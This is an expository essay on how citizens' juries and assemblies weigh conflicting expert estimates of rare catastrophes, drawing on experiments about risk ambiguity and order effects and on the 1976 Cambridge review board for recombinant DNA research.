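# How citizens' panels handle expert disagreement about rare technological catastrophes

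## Lay panels, expert witnesses and what a sensible judgement would be

A lay panel is a group of non-specialists who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it among themselves and give a judgement. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed the basic design in the 1980s. He feared that elected governments had delegated so much to experts that the experts had become something close to guardians (Moore, 2020, *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*). Such panels are now fairly common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counted 716 that public authorities in 28 member countries convened between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens in all (*Citizen participation and deliberation*).

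Some panels have had to judge technologies that some experts called safe and others called potentially disastrous, such as research that moves genes between species, stores for nuclear waste, or schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This was unusually hard because the panel members could not check the science themselves, and the people who could check it disagreed.

### Kinds of panel and how they work

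Three designs account for most of the cases that matter here.

| Design | Usual size | Time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 50 | Several days | Written recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 200 | Weeks or months | Recommendations, usually after a vote |
| Deliberative poll | 130 to 500 | Two surveys, with reading, experts and discussion in between | Measured opinion, with no agreed report |

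Ned Crosby ran the first citizens' juries in the United States in 1971, and James Fishkin set up the deliberative poll in 1988, according to Escobar and Elstub's *Forms of Mini-Publics*. Citizens' assemblies date from 2004, when British Columbia convened one on electoral reform.

A panel's design affects how much weight its verdict deserves. Fishkin, in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, argues that a jury of 25 or so is too small for anyone to check whether it resembles the public, or whether its changes of mind are more than noise. Sampling error supports this, since an even split in a random sample of 25 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 in a sample of 400. He adds that juries press their members towards consensus, whereas a deliberative poll collects final views in confidential questionnaires. But juries have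 an advantage he doesn't mention, which is that their members can agree to a proposal on conditions they write themselves, while people in a poll mostly answer questions that somebody else drafted.

In practice, organisers choose panel members through a two-stage lottery, rather than drawing them directly from the population as textbook accounts describe. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) sets out the process. Organisers first invite a large random sample of people. Those who are willing form a pool, and an algorithm draws the panel from it under quotas. A panel of 100 might need exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. Organisers use quotas because the pool is usually "highly self-selected on important demographic and ideological dimensions", according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). Correcting this skew means giving some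 volunteers a better chance of a seat than others.

Quotas reliably make a panel representative only on the attributes they cover. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and drew panels from it under different rules. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's spread of concern about climate change no better than plain random draws did. Adding party allegiance to the quotas hardly helped, and only an explicit quota on climate concern substantially reduced the mismatch. For a panel on a feared technology, the equivalent attribute is how worried people already are about it, and without a quota on that, whether the panel reflects the public's spread of worry is left to chance.

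An oversight group of specialists and interested parties usually checks the briefing material first. Panel members then read it, hear and question expert witnesses, deliberate in small groups with a facilitator, and finish with a vote, a report or a second survey. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes three Scottish juries on wind farms, held in 2013 and 2014. The juries had 47 members in total, and each jury met on two Saturdays. Each heard one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, and a question session of about 20 minutes followed. They answered leftover questions by email, and the jurors deliberated without them on the second Saturday.

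Members get little time with an expert, yet Roberts and colleagues cite research in which the information given to members had the greatest influence on their opinions. Curato, Farrell and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence in Deliberative Mini-Publics*, note a frequent worry that sponsors will use expert evidence to steer the result. Neutral witnesses are a partial safeguard because they can help members see how values and evidence trade off, but Lightbody and Roberts (2019), in *Experts*, concede that people who are both impartial and well informed are hard to find.

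### Why a rare catastrophe is hard to judge

A rare catastrophic risk is a very large and often irreversible harm whose probability is small or unknown and cannot be estimated from past frequencies. Car accidents happen often enough for insurers to count them, but engineered organisms do not escape and wreck ecosystems often enough for anyone to do the same. Each expert therefore estimates the probability from models, analogies and judgement, and the estimates can differ very widely.

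Experience does little to show which expert is right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 for each use of a technology, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If the first use is harmless, that favours the second expert by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1, because the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.9999. Even if every use carries the same independent risk, it takes about 230 harmless uses to shift the odds between the two by a factor of ten. A single disaster would shift the odds a hundredfold towards the first expert, but too late for the panel's advice to prevent it.

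If a panel approves a technology and nothing goes wrong, that is little evidence that it judged well, because a rare catastrophe would probably not have happened even if the panel had underestimated the risk.

When experts disagree, they may be disagreeing about at least four different things. For example, a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population, could suppress mosquitoes, which kill more than 700,000 people a year by some estimates that Fishkin cites. Two biologists might disagree about the probability that losing the mosquitoes would starve the animals that eat them. They might agree on that but disagree about whether the harm would be a local dip in bird numbers or a wider collapse. They might disagree about whether anyone could reverse the harm once the modified insects had crossed a border. Or they might agree on all of this and still disagree about whether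 the risk is worth taking for the lives saved.

A panel that hears only a single summary figure will miss important differences between risks. A 1 in 10 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths both average 1,000 deaths, but a reasonable person might treat them quite differently, especially if society could recover from one and not the other.

Whether a risk is worth taking is a question of values, and a toxicologist has no special authority over it. Values also affect how people settle factual questions. Moore points out that any decision to rely on an expert's claim carries "inductive risk", the chance that the claim is wrong, so someone has to decide whether wrongly trusting it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it. When one mistake would cause a delay and the other would destroy an ecosystem, the evidence alone cannot determine how much proof to require.

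### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the standard formulation of the problem a panel member faces when two qualified people contradict each other. A novice faces two rival experts, has no opinion of his own in their field that he trusts, and will not become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that could justify him in believing one expert over the other.

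The first evidence a novice can use is the experts' own arguments. Much of what they say is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot check whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. But he can follow the debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. The novice may still mistake polish for knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly.

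Next, the novice can ask how many other experts take each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when a head count means something. Let H be the claim that a technology is dangerous, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is the product of two ratios:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false).

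If expert Y follows expert X just as readily when hypothesis H is false as when it is true, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, nor would that of a hundred such followers. The number of experts who agree matters only to the extent that they reached their views partly independently, and a novice often cannot tell whether they did. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but holds that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general.

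Credentials and the ratings of other experts are the third kind. A degree shows that established people in a field found the candidate competent by their own standards, so it is another form of agreement. It has the same weakness, because if the whole field shares a bias, that bias also affects who gets a degree.

An outsider can more easily see an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both of the opposing experts have something to gain. A novice can also detect one expert's consultancy fee much more easily than a bias shared by a whole discipline, whose members may exaggerate their findings to win funding.

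Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but he can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. In practice, a juror cannot research the witnesses' past predictions. Rare catastrophes, which Goldman does not discuss, add the problem that even a known track record may not show which expert is right. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the probability was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. At best, a panel can ask how well each expert has predicted related but more frequent events, such as equipment faults or near misses.

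Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". For rare catastrophic risks it should probably be more pessimistic, because the best evidence is mostly missing. A panel can still learn something about how witnesses perform under questioning, whether those who agree reached their views separately, and what each stands to gain, but only if it has time to ask.

The panel also does not have to choose between the experts. Members can combine the estimates, for example by averaging them, or look for a course of action that makes sense whichever expert is right. Moore makes a related objection, that the whole framing suits cases like the eclipse, where the claim is simple and its bearing on the decision is clear, and that policy problems are rarely like that.

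### Who decides the means?

One possible solution, proposed by the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, is for citizens to choose the aims of policy and experts to work out how to achieve them. Expert knowledge then acts as an "external filter" that rules out discredited theories before citizens and politicians deliberate. On his view, citizens need not understand the science as long as certain mechanisms keep the experts honest. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, lists four: experts who share the citizens' outlook, people who share enough of the experts' knowledge to check them, competition between rival experts, and penalties for those who fail or deceive. She adds that Christiano's citizens also judge how well others have pursued those aims.

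Christiano's critics think this still leaves experts too much power. John Parkinson replies that citizens rightly care about means as well as ends. Roberts and colleagues agree, arguing that Christiano's scheme lets experts make large decisions without the public's consent. Mark Brown, a political theorist, wants a culture of public scrutiny around expertise, so that someone can notice when experts pick convenient statistics or misrepresent their opponents. Moore adds that lay people can question an expert's reasoning without being able to reproduce it, much as a well-read outsider can talk with physicists without ever running an experiment.

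The critics seem to have the better case on rare catastrophic risks. A filter works when the experts in a field broadly agree and the theories it removes are fringe ones. If respected specialists' estimates of the chance of disaster differ a hundredfold, the filter lets both through and doesn't help citizens choose between them. Choosing the means also involves much of what people care about. For example, whether to proceed all at once or in stages that someone can halt is a question of method, but it determines who bears the risk if the optimists are wrong.

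Christiano is still right that a panel of 25 people should not produce its own figure for the probability of a reactor accident. Fishkin likewise thinks the public's special contribution is to say what should be done, given the arguments on each side, and he does not expect a short course to turn anyone into an expert. A sensible panel therefore scrutinises the experts' estimates and decides what to do, taking into account how far apart they are.

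### Five tests of a panel's judgement

Outcomes can rarely show whether a panel was right, so evaluators have to judge it by how it reached its advice and what that advice contained.

1. Did the panel learn what the experts disagreed about? A report that says only "experts differ" fails. A good one shows whether the quarrel concerned the probability, the size of the harm, its reversibility or the value of taking the risk.

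2. Did it respond to both probability and stakes? Members who reject anything with a conceivable path to disaster have ignored probability, and members who wave a disaster away as unlikely have ignored the stakes. The cleanest check is to change one of the numbers and see whether the advice moves. Experimenters can do that, but a real panel usually hears one set of figures.

3. Did it probe the witnesses' evidence and interests? Useful signs include follow-up questions, requests for further witnesses, and attention to who pays whom.

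4. Did its advice fit the uncertainty? Under wide disagreement one would expect conditions, monitoring, stopping rules or small reversible steps. Some technologies do not come in small steps, however, and a long list of conditions can be a way of avoiding a decision.

5. Would another panel, or another list of witnesses, have reached the same verdict? Members tend to think so. In research that Escobar and Elstub describe, participants were confident that a second group would make similar recommendations, but confidence is not a replication. In Germany, organisers of "planning cells" typically run six to ten groups of about 25 people at once on the same question, which makes a direct comparison possible. With a single panel, the nearest substitute is to compare it with other panels that faced a similar question and heard different people.

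## How people combine conflicting risk estimates: experiments

Suppose a panel hears two experts on a technology that could cause an accident killing a million people. One puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. A member who wants a single number needs a pooling rule, a way of combining several probabilities into one. The most familiar rule is the arithmetic mean, which adds the two probabilities and divides by two. It gives about 1 in 200, or 5,000 expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the million lives at stake). The geometric mean, which multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, gives 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths, a fiftyfold difference from the same testimony.

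If the organisers now invite a third witness, the result depends on whom they choose.

| Witnesses | Expected deaths, arithmetic mean | Expected deaths, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| One pessimist, one optimist | 5,000 | 100 |
| One pessimist, two optimists | 3,300 | 22 |
| Two pessimists, one optimist | 6,700 | 460 |

Replacing the second optimist on the witness list with a second pessimist doubles the arithmetic mean of the witnesses' risk estimates, but multiplies the geometric mean by more than 20.

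Neither rule is always correct. The arithmetic mean is right if one expert has the true probability and the panel has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 1 in 100, which alone contributes 5,000 expected deaths. The total stays above that even if the more optimistic expert lowers her estimate to 1 in a billion. The higher estimate therefore almost entirely determines the result, whether or not it is well founded.

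The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts are making rough guesses at the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then tend to cancel. However, one overconfident optimist can lower it sharply. If the optimist said 1 in a billion, expected deaths would fall from 100 to about 3, and if a witness called the accident impossible, they would fall to zero whatever anyone else said.

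With equal weights, both rules also count the third witness in full, although by Goldman's argument an optimist who merely follows another optimist should add nothing. The disagreement is also lost in any single pooled figure. If two experts both say 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths is still 100, but a panel whose experts disagree has much more reason to pay for research into which of them is right.

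### The shopping-mall experiment

Few panel members would do this arithmetic, so it matters how people combine conflicting estimates without it. For *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) recruited 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person imagined having to move to one of two areas, which differed only in the risk of a disease linked to pollution. For Area A, the person saw the results of two scientific studies that disagreed. For Area B, the person saw one precise figure, which a computer program adjusted until the person found the two areas equally acceptable. That final figure was the single risk estimate the person treated as equivalent to the two conflicting studies.

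In the most revealing version, participants saw two studies of a non-fatal nerve disorder in Area A, one estimating the risk at 110 cases per million people and the other at 240. Anyone who gave the studies equal weight would answer 175. One group saw the lower figure first and another saw the higher one first, and the researchers told both groups that the order meant nothing. They told two other groups that one study was more recent.

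| Studies, in the order shown | People | Mean answer | Answered 110 | Answered 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | None | 13 (22%) |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 4 (14%) | 1 (3%) |
| 110, then a later study with 240 | 94 | 197 | None | 23 (24%) |
| 240, then a later study with 110 | 74 | 159 | 18 (24%) | None |

Viscusi and colleagues found signs of ambiguity aversion and a recency effect here. People who are averse to ambiguity treat a risk whose probability is uncertain as worse than a known risk at the middle of the same range. In a recency effect, people give more weight to the evidence they heard last. The recency effect was stronger. Reversing the order moved the mean by 21, whereas the average of the means for the two undated orders was about 181, only 6 above the midpoint. One of the groups had only 29 people, but the difference between the orders is about three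 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But most people did not behave this way. Among those who did not answer exactly 110 or 240, the mean was about 177 in both undated groups. The whole order effect came from the minority who picked one study and ignored the other, because the order influenced which study they picked. In a jury of 25, perhaps four to six people would hold a view of the risk that depended on who spoke last.

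The wider gap between the two dated groups is harder to criticise. A later study may use better methods, so it is reasonable to trust it more, but probably not to ignore the earlier one entirely, as about a quarter of these people did.

The size of the disagreement also mattered. When the studies gave 150 and 200 cases per million, reversing the order of the undated studies made no difference, and both groups' answers averaged about 178. In another version, the disease was a fatal lymph cancer, and everyone learned that the studies averaged 130 cases per million. Some people saw a range of 125 to 155, and others saw a range of 105 to 135. The first group gave significantly higher answers, which Viscusi and colleagues attribute to fear of the worst case rather than dislike of uncertainty itself.

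Ambiguity aversion is not obviously a mistake. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people making a single decision should treat an uncertain probability like its average. When decisions are repeated, the uncertain option can even be the better choice, since someone who tries it learns more about the risk and can switch back if the news is bad. But this argument applies only to technologies that society can try on a small scale and then withdraw, because nobody can switch back after an irreversible catastrophe.

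### Does the last witness win?

Researchers who study criminal trials have examined recency more thoroughly. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) restates the results, which cover 120 people and 715 final ratings of guilt. Participants gave clearly higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. Some also gave a provisional rating halfway through, which amplified the influence of what came afterwards.

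Qiao and Lagnado likewise found that the timing of judgements matters. Among 159 people, those who judged guilt once, after all the evidence, showed no order effect, while those who revised their judgement at each step gave more weight to later evidence. But Bessis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which late incriminating evidence produced more guilty verdicts even though jurors had been told to withhold judgement until they had heard everything. The experimenters suspected that later evidence was easier to remember.

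Recency may also shift people's estimates without changing their decisions. In *Law and order effects* (2022), late evidence influenced ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty more than early evidence did, but order did not affect conviction rates. A panel that votes yes or no might therefore be less sensitive to order than one that rates the size of a risk.

These results suggest easy precautions for panels, such as varying the order of speakers between small groups and avoiding straw polls between witnesses. They don't show how long the recency effect lasts. Participants read a short case and gave an answer, whereas the Scottish wind-farm jurors heard their witnesses on one Saturday and deliberated on another. Researchers have also looked for recency effects in a real panel, South Korea's 2017 panel on nuclear reactors.

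### Alarm, or a retreat to old opinions

Viscusi and Magat used the term "alarmist learning" for a stronger reaction, in which people overreact to new information about a risk. Later surveys on environmental hazards found a similar pattern when risk assessments diverged. People gave the high estimate far more weight than it would get under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. They did so whether the figures came from government or industry. Smokers were less likely than nonsmokers to overweight the high estimate and more often just averaged the competing figures.

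Not every experiment finds alarmist learning, in which people revise their estimates further than new information justifies. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, asked 608 college students to forecast the average local temperature for 2011 to 2020. She then showed them forecasts that she attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, with numbers that varied from student to student, and let them revise their own. On average, the students did not revise too far. Their new forecasts were close to a weighted average of their original forecast and the two outside ones, although the weights did not follow Bayes' rule.

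The students gave more weight to their own original forecasts the further apart the scientists and the environmental groups were. Cameron remarks that this could help those running "campaigns of obfuscation" to find the audiences most open to them. The study used a convenience sample, and a temperature forecast is less frightening than a probability of disaster. But if the result carries over, it is a serious problem for panels on divided sciences, because wide disagreement among the witnesses would leave members roughly where they started. The verdict would then depend heavily on how worried the members were when they arrived, which the usual demographic quotas do little to control.

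A panel prone to alarm needs help seeing how much support the high estimate has. If members instead fall back on their old opinions, they need to understand why the experts disagree, so that they have a reason to reconsider.

### Conflict and agreed uncertainty

Two experts can agree that the chance of an event lies between 30% and 70%, or one can say 30% and the other 70%. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally prefer the agreed range and rate sources who contradict each other as less credible. He suggests this is because contradiction makes people suspect that someone is incompetent or dishonest, and forces them to disagree with at least one source. But when the outcome was bad, people divided almost evenly between the agreed range and conflicting estimates, and when a bad outcome was also very likely, they preferred conflicting estimates.

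Recent experiments support the finding on credibility. Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, showed 100 British and American adults two bloggers' estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a new medicine would work. Bloggers who agreed on a range of 30% to 70% scored 41 out of 100 for credibility, but when one said 30% and the other 70%, they scored 24. People also valued the agreed range as much as a known 45% chance of success, but the conflicting estimates only as much as a known 38% chance.

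In a second experiment, with 195 people, Zhu and colleagues described some of the sources as doctors, but their credibility still fell from 62 to 51 when they disagreed. About a third of participants did not rate the conflicting sources as less credible, and they tended to be more trusting in general. In a third experiment, offsetting the loss of credibility also reduced the effect on people's preferences. Organisers could try something similar by having a neutral witness explain, before the opposing experts speak, why competent people reach such different figures.

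Shou, Gulliver and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict*, found much the same in a representative sample of 805 Australians. Conflicting information about hypothetical COVID-19 treatments made people less willing to take a treatment and less trusting of the information's sources. In these experiments, conflict made people less inclined to choose something new that promised a benefit. On a panel, the same reaction would favour leaving things as they are, so it would count against a disputed safeguard as much as against a risky technology.

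People may dislike conflicting estimates mainly when they can compare them directly with something better. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. Their choices did not depend on whether the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates or from an agreed range (ambiguity). But when they chose between a conflicting lottery and an otherwise identical ambiguous one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. Panels almost never face that second choice. They compare an uncertain technology with doing without it, so conflict between witnesses may reduce members' trust in the witnesses more than it changes the verdict.

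The experiment that came closest to studying catastrophes tested professionals rather than lay people. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people at American insurance companies to price cover for homes facing $100,000 of damage from flood, hurricane or fire. In some scenarios, two risk-modelling firms agreed that the yearly chance of damage was 1%. In others, they agreed only on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one firm estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the 1% scenarios, the insurers charged on average 25% more for one-year contracts when the firms agreed on a range and 30% more when the firms disagreed. Across all three hazards, the difference between the prices for a range and for disagreement was not statistically significant.

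Cabantous and colleagues interpret the higher prices as ambiguity aversion, but some of the increase could come from how insurers averaged the two estimates. They chose 1% for comparison because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. The arithmetic mean is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would have charged about 25% more even without any aversion to ambiguity. The researchers checked for this and still found a significant effect, but the check as printed uses an expected loss of $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250, so it may have corrected for too little. The medians are better evidence of ambiguity aversion, since they rose by between 50% and 92.5%, far more than the 25% that averaging can explain.

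The type of hazard influenced how the insurers explained the conflict. For house fires, 44% agreed that at least one firm had not done its work well when the firms gave conflicting figures, compared with 15% when they gave the same figure. For floods and hurricanes, the differences were not significant. Insurers have plenty of data on fires and expect experts to agree about them, but they may regard disagreement about hurricanes as normal. This is mildly encouraging for panels on rare catastrophes, because people who expect experts to disagree may be less quick to conclude that one of them has done poor work.

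### From nerve disease to a million deaths

None of these experiments involved a catastrophe on the scale of the opening example. The two experts in that example differ by a factor of 10,000, whereas the two nerve-disease studies differed by a factor of about two and the insurers' modelling firms by a factor of four.

When estimates are as far apart as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000, the same habits have very different consequences. A member who considers only the pessimist expects 10,000 deaths, one who takes the arithmetic mean expects about 5,000, and one who considers only the optimist expects one. Compared with averaging, relying on the high estimate only doubles the expected deaths, while relying on the low one cuts them by a factor of thousands. If people still tended to pick the last study they saw, putting the optimist last would therefore shift their answer further from the average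 than putting the pessimist last. It is unknown whether they would. With estimates this far apart, people might stop treating the figures as quantities and ask instead which expert to believe.

### Do groups correct these habits?

The people in these experiments also made their judgments without questioning an expert or talking to each other. Discussion might help, because someone who has ignored one of the studies is likely to meet someone who hasn't. But it might also spread an error through the group.

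The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view comes from Colorado. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups. The groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. This is group polarisation, in which discussion moves a like-minded group further in the direction it already leaned. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same researchers add that opinions within the groups became more alike and that even anonymous statements became more extreme, so members had to some extent changed their minds and were not just going along with the group in public.

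There are two usual explanations. One is that when a group leans one way, most of the arguments its members hear support that view. The other is that people who want the other members' approval tend to move towards, or slightly past, what they think the group's view is.

Fishkin replies that a well-designed event removes the conditions for polarisation. Moderators stop the majority from dominating, and balanced briefings supply arguments that a one-sided group would never produce itself. His main evidence is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in 2019, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analyse as a field experiment in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that 523 Americans read briefings vetted by experts from both parties, met in moderated small groups and questioned panels of competing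 experts. Participants were more likely to moderate their views, but only in the short run, and PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) invites students to discuss why people eventually went back to their old opinions. This fading matters less for a citizens' panel because it usually reports soon after it deliberates.

The two events do not really contradict each other, because they differed in more than their moderators and briefings. The Colorado researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people together, while Fishkin recruited a national cross-section. The mix of participants alone might explain why the Dallas groups did not polarise as the Boulder groups did. To show that moderators and briefings prevent polarisation, researchers would have to provide them to like-minded groups and see whether the polarisation disappeared.

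Random selection does not guarantee a balance of views at every table. If a population is evenly divided between people who fear a technology and people who don't, about 45% of randomly drawn tables of seven will split five to two or more unevenly. Organisers can avoid this by asking members about their fears beforehand and seating them so that each table is balanced.

Nobody in Colorado or Dallas had to combine two experts' probabilities, so neither event shows whether discussion keeps people from giving too much weight to the last estimate they see or to the worst case. A secret vote may correct some of this bias without discussion. In the shopping-mall experiment, reversing the order of the undated studies moved the mean answer by 21 cases per million but the median, the answer of the person in the middle, by only 5. A secret vote works rather like a median because someone with an extreme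 view of the risk counts for no more than anyone else, whereas in a discussion that aims at consensus, that person can hold out or win others over.

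## Biological hazards: recombinant DNA in Cambridge in 1976 and animal transplants in Canada in 2001

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether to let Harvard and MIT carry out some of the more hazardous kinds of gene-splicing experiments. Nobel laureates took opposite sides, and no scientist could offer a well-founded probability of disaster. The council paused the experiments and asked a board of residents for advice, and the board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. In 2001 Canada put a similar question about animal transplants to six citizens' juries, and the advisory group running the juries told the government not to proceed.

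### The feared accident in Cambridge

In recombinant DNA research, scientists join genes from different organisms and put them into a cell, often a bacterium, that copies them as it multiplies. In 1971 a scientist objected to a colleague's plan to insert SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The fear was that the hybrid would escape from the laboratory, survive and cause a new disease (Park and Thacher, 1977, *Dealing With Experts*). The experiment never took place. In 1974 molecular biologists called for a pause on certain other experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 (the most secure).

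Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. In The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, Francis Pipkin, the associate dean whose committee approved the research, said "There is no evidence from which to decide", because nobody had done such work before, but he also saw no reason to think it "ultra-dangerous". Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute who testified in Cambridge, said in a March 1977 talk that scientists could not accurately describe the probability of the hazards or even their nature, and that it was as misleading to call an epidemic certain as to call the experiments harmless. Her talk appears in the U.S. House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

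The council held two public hearings before overflowing audiences. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the ban by three months. Councillors had asked the scientists whether there was zero risk. The scientists answered in terms of probability, which lay people received poorly, according to an anniversary article in Cambridge Day (2026). The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted "a 100 per cent guarantee" before he would vote for the research, according to Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*.

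The scientists' caution also counted against them. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that people took the researchers' willingness to stop work as an admission that it was dangerous. Researchers rarely give up work without a reason, so the pause was evidence that they took the possible harm seriously. But it showed very little about the probability of that harm, because a careful scientist might pause over a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic as readily as over a 1 in 10 chance.

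### Nine residents, chosen by hand

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter of 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought that if a board mixed supporters and opponents with neutral citizens, the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also decided against a board of scientists, because scientists themselves disagreed and few who knew the subject were still undecided. He instead approached residents from different parts of the city himself, without using a lottery.

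Sullivan named nine people, with the city's health commissioner as chairman. The others were a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, another former city councillor, a researcher in urban and environmental policy, and a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee. None of them did biological research, so they were lay people on the disputed question. But they were hardly a cross-section of Cambridge, since two had sat on the council and five had some background in health care or its oversight.

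Later accounts disagree about the board's size. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, describes eight members, and Cambridge Day gives seven. Sullivan lists nine, including the health commissioner, whom the count of eight probably leaves out. According to Park and Thacher, he gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and the board had equal numbers of men and women. Without him, Sullivan's list has four of each. The city therefore appointed nine people, eight of whom could vote, and neither number matches Cambridge Day's seven.

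### Seventy-five hours of testimony

Sullivan gave the board a narrow remit but considerable powers. It had to consider whether research at the P3 level could have "any adverse effect on public health within the City", which excluded P4 work and people's other objections to genetic engineering. The board could hire scientific consultants with his approval, ask for laboratory plans, and obtain reports from the committees that oversaw biological hazards at Harvard and MIT.

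He originally allowed the board two months, but it took more than four and heard 75 hours of testimony in open and closed sessions. Cambridge Day says it met twice a week. Its witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians, and members of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists that had campaigned for stricter rules. The board ran its proceedings rather like a trial, with each side making its case, and all its members helped to decide which issues remained unresolved.

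Sheldon Krimsky, the policy researcher on the board, described its reasoning in comments published with Park and Thacher's article. Members noticed that many of the scientists' assurances of safety rested on assumptions, analogies, evolutionary theory and extrapolation from a few results rather than on hard data. Some members doubted that the results of tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. The board also saw that the NIH guidelines dealt mainly with organisms that would spread quickly and less with diseases that take years to appear. It therefore recommended a national registry of people who did the research, so that others could study their health over the long term.

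Krimsky was judging his own board's work, and he was not a typical member of the public. But these criticisms are specific, and a person can make them without being able to run the experiments. The members could ask whether anyone had measured how often *E. coli* survives in a drain, outside a carefully controlled test, without knowing the survival rate themselves.

### The verdict and the praise

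In December 1976 the board agreed that P3 research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines with further conditions. The most important was that every P3 experiment use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The board also wanted researchers to monitor for escaping genetic material, the universities to strengthen their safety committees, and the city to create a biohazards committee of its own. It asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry, which they did not yet cover.

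Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who chaired the board by the end, told Dalton that the board had taken the extra conditions from other groups' reports. The requirement for weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. This was a sensible division of labour, because experts had proposed the biological safeguards and the board only had to choose among them.

In its report, the board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". It added that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". On the board's view, scientists would need the public's consent to impose a risk even if they had correctly calculated it to be 1 in a million.

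Two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research both praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed recombinant DNA work, said that it had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was impressed but thought P4 experiments would have been safe enough in a P3 laboratory with weakened bacteria. Hayes replied that some P4 work might later move down to P3 laboratories, and that the precaution placed little burden on researchers. Singer said that the report should quiet doubts that lay people could deal with complex technical questions.

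Praise from an opponent of the research is stronger evidence of a sound decision than praise from people who got what they wanted, but a compromise tends to please both sides for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. This one let Meselson's colleagues start work and gave Wald a public statement that scientists could not regulate themselves.

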